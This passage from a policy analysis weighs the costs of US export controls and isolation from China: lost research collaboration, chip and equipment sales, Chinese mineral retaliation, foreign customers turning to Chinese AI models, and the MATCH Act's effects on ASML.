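What Chinese researchers lost also shows what they had gained from American partners. A government that wants to slow China's science could see the results of Aghion and colleagues as a success. Many American restrictions responded to real problems, including corporate espionage and pressure on foreign companies in China to hand over technology.

The United States did not clearly come out ahead, however. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, and about 99,000 in the United States were working with Chinese colleagues. If the losses of citations that the two studies found applied to all of them, the total for each country would be equivalent to the work of

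China: 146,000 × 6% ≈ 8,800 researchers

United States: 99,000 × 10.5% ≈ 10,400 researchers

This comparison is rough, because the American estimate comes from the life sciences and the average researcher's citations differ between the countries. Aghion and colleagues believe that China lost more because more of its researchers were affected. But if the losses are close to equal, the restrictions slowed both countries and did little for the American lead.

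Open-weight models can also help a rival. WIRED found that more than 100 NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions used Meta's Llama, compared with about 60 American papers that used Qwen. Chinese researchers thus benefited greatly from a model that an American company had paid to train. Now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, more of the benefit goes to American researchers. An American ban on those models would end that benefit, while Chinese researchers would keep what they had already gained from Llama.

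Chinese students who earn American doctorates learn skills that papers do not teach. Some take those skills home, and others stay and use them in American laboratories. Stricter entry rules keep out students who would have stayed as well as those who would have left, and those turned away may learn much the same things in London or Toronto.

The most valuable secrets are in companies rather than universities, and an employee could take them to a Chinese competitor. Excluding foreign staff would reduce that risk, but some laboratories could lose more than half of their technical workforce. A laboratory can instead limit access to weights and training methods to the people whose jobs require it, which also protects against theft by Americans.

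## Lost sales, retaliation and customers who turn elsewhere

Companies also lose customers because of isolation. American chip companies fund most of their research from sales, so they argue that export controls slow the research that keeps them ahead. Companies can lose more if other governments retaliate or foreign customers find another supplier.

### From lost sales to lost research

The best evidence on lost sales comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The four economists work for the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, so they have no commercial interest in chip sales. They studied what happened to American suppliers after BIS added a Chinese customer to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared these suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size,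 in the same industry, whose customers BIS had not listed.

In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. That is an average of $857 million per company, or about $130 billion for all 156. The total is a one-time fall in market value, not a yearly loss of sales. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Three years later, the suppliers still had not found replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

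Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that companies protected their long-term plans. But some of the lost jobs may have been in research. The company accounts in the study end in 2022, before the AI boom.

Estimates of lost research usually come from groups with ties to the industry. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group, in a study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American companies 37% of their revenue within three to five years. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, put the first-year loss from a full break at about $77 billion in sales and $14 billion in research. Its research figure is what one gets by assuming that companies spend a fixed share of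 sales on research:

$77 billion × 18% ≈ $14 billion

This overstates the loss if a company can sell the same chips to somebody else, or if it has cash to spare. Both were true of Nvidia in 2026. China and other restricted markets once supplied about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2023), and Nvidia predicted that growth elsewhere would more than make up for lost sales there. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

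Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is more than three times the $8.2 billion it reported in operating expenses, including research, for the previous quarter, so its research budget did not depend on Chinese sales.

While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in Shanghai goes to a buyer in Texas, and the company loses only the difference in price. Nvidia loses more on a chip it designed for one market. When BIS required a licence for the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel, according to Game Industry Library. Licensed sales had brought in only about $50 million by late 2025. TrendForce reports that large Chinese orders never came, which Nvidia blamed partly on geopolitical tension and competition. The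 charge equals about six days of Nvidia's profit at the rate of autumn 2026.

The shortage may end, and Nvidia is unusually rich. A maker of ordinary chipmaking tools could have much more trouble replacing a Chinese customer. Current sales also don't reflect Huang's longer-term worry that Chinese developers will get used to Huawei's software and take it abroad.

### American satellites after 1999

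Opponents of broad controls often point to satellites. In the 1990s two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers work out why rockets carrying American satellites had failed. Congress feared the advice would also improve China's missiles. From March 1999 it put commercial communications satellites under the same rules as weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Companies then needed State Department approval to sell satellites and even small parts to close allies.

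American companies' share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the three years before the change to about 41% in the mid-2000s. European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which China could launch because they contained no parts covered by the American rules.

The controls probably caused only part of this fall. American companies had built the large Iridium and Globalstar networks in the late 1990s, which made their earlier share unusually high, and demand collapsed after the dot-com crash. European manufacturers had also improved. In a US government survey, companies put the sales they had lost to the rules at about $590 million a year between 2003 and 2006. Satellite makers worldwide were earning about $10 billion a year, so the drop of 22 percentage points was worth

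$10 billion × 22% = $2.2 billion a year

Based on these figures, the controls explain roughly a quarter of it. The true share could be higher, because a company cannot count customers who never asked for a price. It could also be lower, because the survey covered more than satellites.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. Congress allowed the change, and in 2014 the government moved most of them to the Commerce Department's list. The United States thus gave up the worldwide control, which had mostly annoyed allies, but kept the ban on exports to China, the country it was worried about.

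The satellite precedent fits AI models better than AI chips. Satellite buyers could turn to Europe, and users of a closed American model can turn to an open-weight Chinese one, but nobody outside the United States sells a chip as good as Nvidia's best.

### China's control over minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of materials that other countries need. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining used in radar and communications chips. It also makes most of the strong rare earth magnets used in electric motors and weapons.

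On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them, this time in response to new American tariffs. That October it announced controls on foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This copied the American practice of claiming jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

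Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the mineral ban for a year and shelved the October rules, while the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps exporting the minerals.

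The November 2026 rule on renting chips strained that bargain. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The mineral ban would have returned automatically when its suspension ended on 27 November, but the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. The ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

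Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the suspension's new end date to the US-China trade truce. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the truce is due to end in January. China gave up little by waiting, because it can make the same threat again in a few weeks, when the two governments must decide whether to extend the truce.

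China can also retaliate without announcing anything, by taking longer over licence applications. Stan reports that US officials had already complained that magnets were arriving too slowly.

Some of this retaliation was a response to tariffs, so not all of it can be attributed to AI controls. But retaliation can undo a control. In 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. A control that the United States is willing to trade away may still be useful in negotiations, but it will not hold back China's chip designers for long.

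### How foreign customers respond

The June 2026 order to Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason to worry about American suppliers. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that European and Asian customers now look to "less erratic sources", and that China is the only real alternative. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also predicts that some countries will choose Chinese AI. Both are opinion pieces, and neither gives figures on customers who have left.

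Fable's 18-day outage shows why a business might worry. Software contracts often promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 8.8 hours of failure a year. At 432 hours, the outage would use up 49 years of that allowance. The actual damage was smaller than this suggests, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. But *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts.

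The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, to about 61% of use among its top models, is weak evidence of a reaction to the order. The rise began in late 2024, and low prices explain much of it. OpenRouter also misses requests that customers send straight to a developer, and models that companies run on their own computers. Nor does a share of use equal a share of spending. If Chinese models handled 61% of the text at a tenth of the price, their share of the money would be

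(0.61 × 0.1) ÷ (0.61 × 0.1 + 0.39) ≈ 14%

Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That is hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim that China already has the larger share of the global AI market, though the claim may be true of downloads.

A cautious customer can keep paying for the best American model while keeping a downloaded Chinese one ready in case of another order. The American developer would lose no sales at first, but it would find it harder to raise prices, and Washington would have less to threaten the customer with.

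Governments can go further and build their own AI. Switzerland's public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, and the European Union has planned a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. These programmes began before the June order, but the order gave their supporters a good example to cite.

Few countries can afford to keep up with the leaders. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of the most advanced AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If a government matched the leader's budget today and then kept its spending flat, in two years it would have between a twelfth and a quarter of the money it needed. The paper therefore recommends more modest steps, such as running models on domestic computers, sharing capacity within a region and negotiating guarantees of access.

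Most of these data centres will use Nvidia chips. Restricting American models may therefore move some foreign spending from Anthropic to Nvidia. Restricting chips as well would block the cheapest way for foreign customers to become less dependent on American models.

Europe has paid for this kind of independence before. It approved its Galileo navigation satellites in 2002, although anyone could use the American GPS for free. It did so partly because the US military controlled GPS and had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments also wanted work for their own space companies. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020.

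Europe kept using GPS after it built Galileo, and most phones now combine signals from both systems. The United States lost leverage while keeping its users. But Galileo was an easier project than a leading AI model, because a navigation system needs only a few dozen satellites and stays useful for many years. Europe is therefore less likely to build a full substitute for American AI, and more likely to combine American services with Chinese model weights.

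### Allied suppliers and the MATCH Act

When American companies stop selling, companies in allied countries may take the business. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies gained revenue after the listings, and that the effect was stronger for suppliers in allied countries. An American control that allies do not match can therefore shift sales to them without denying China much.

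Allied companies already face limits on what they can sell to China, but the limits leave a good deal open:

| Supplier country | Main limits | Examples of what companies can still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No EUV machines, and licences for advanced immersion DUV machines | Older lithography machines, licensed DUV machines, parts and repairs |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023 | Older equipment and many chipmaking chemicals |
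| South Korea | No high-bandwidth memory without a US licence | Ordinary memory chips |
| Taiwan | US limits on advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC | Less advanced chips, and phone chips for many customers |

The Dutch machines matter most. Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and probably have more than 300 in use. They use some of these machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

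The MATCH Act would try to close this gap. As its sponsors introduced it in April 2026, it would have banned DUV exports to the whole of China and named five Chinese companies for tighter limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A substitute text later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), asks officials to draw up the lists themselves:

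- Within 90 days, US agencies would identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. In deciding what is a chokepoint, they would consider whether China can make comparable machines in large numbers.
- Allies would have 240 days, instead of the original 150, to keep this equipment out of all of China. The Commerce Secretary could add 60 days once.
- Allies would also have to presume denial for supplies to the listed factories, and require licences for servicing machines there.
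- If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. For the listed factories, it could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine with any controlled American content at all.
- The law would expire after five years.

The threat is credible because ASML's DUV machines use light sources from its American subsidiary. IO+ reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, far more than the usually cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing. ASML spent about 15% of its revenue on research in 2024. If the $9 billion is a year's sales, and ASML cut research in proportion, it would spend about $1.4 billion less on research. Orders from chipmakers elsewhere could replace some of the lost sales, as demand elsewhere did for Nvidia.

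A ban on servicing would hurt Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines, because the machines they already have need parts and software updates to keep working. Critics say Chinese engineers would respond by taking the machines apart and copying them. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If he is right, continued sales would bring ASML revenue only for a time.

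ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying US restrictions. Under rules that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company can be punished severely if it backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and EU Trade Commissioner Maros Sefcovic said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has a strong incentive to play up the dispute, but the Dutch government has objected publicly several times.

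The House put the bill in the annual defence bill, but on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might leave it until the new year. The next day ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was on the way to lobby against it.

The satellite case suggests that a rule covering any American content, however small, would give ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to design American parts out of their machines, as European satellite makers tried to do. ASML could not replace its light sources quickly, so the United States would probably get its way for some years, but it might then have less influence over the next generation of machines.

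### What narrow and broad controls cost

A narrow control here means a ban on selling a few kinds of chips and machines to China. A broad one also covers models, rented computing power or customers in many other countries.

| Cost | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and research | Small for Nvidia while chips are scarce, larger for equipment makers | Puts customers worldwide at risk, including those who have substitutes |
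| Retaliation | Has already led to a mineral ban | More occasions for it, and more countries with a grievance |
| Foreign customers | Most can still buy, so they have little reason to leave | All of them have to plan for losing access |
| Allies | Heavy losses for a few companies, such as ASML | Smaller losses for many businesses, and doubts about American promises |

The narrow control clearly harms foreign customers less than the broad one, and it probably loses fewer sales. It has less of an advantage on retaliation, because China reacts to how much a control hurts and to the state of trade talks as well as to how many products it covers. A narrow control can even cost allies more than a broad one. An equipment ban could cost one Dutch company billions of dollars, while a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies costs the Netherlands very little.
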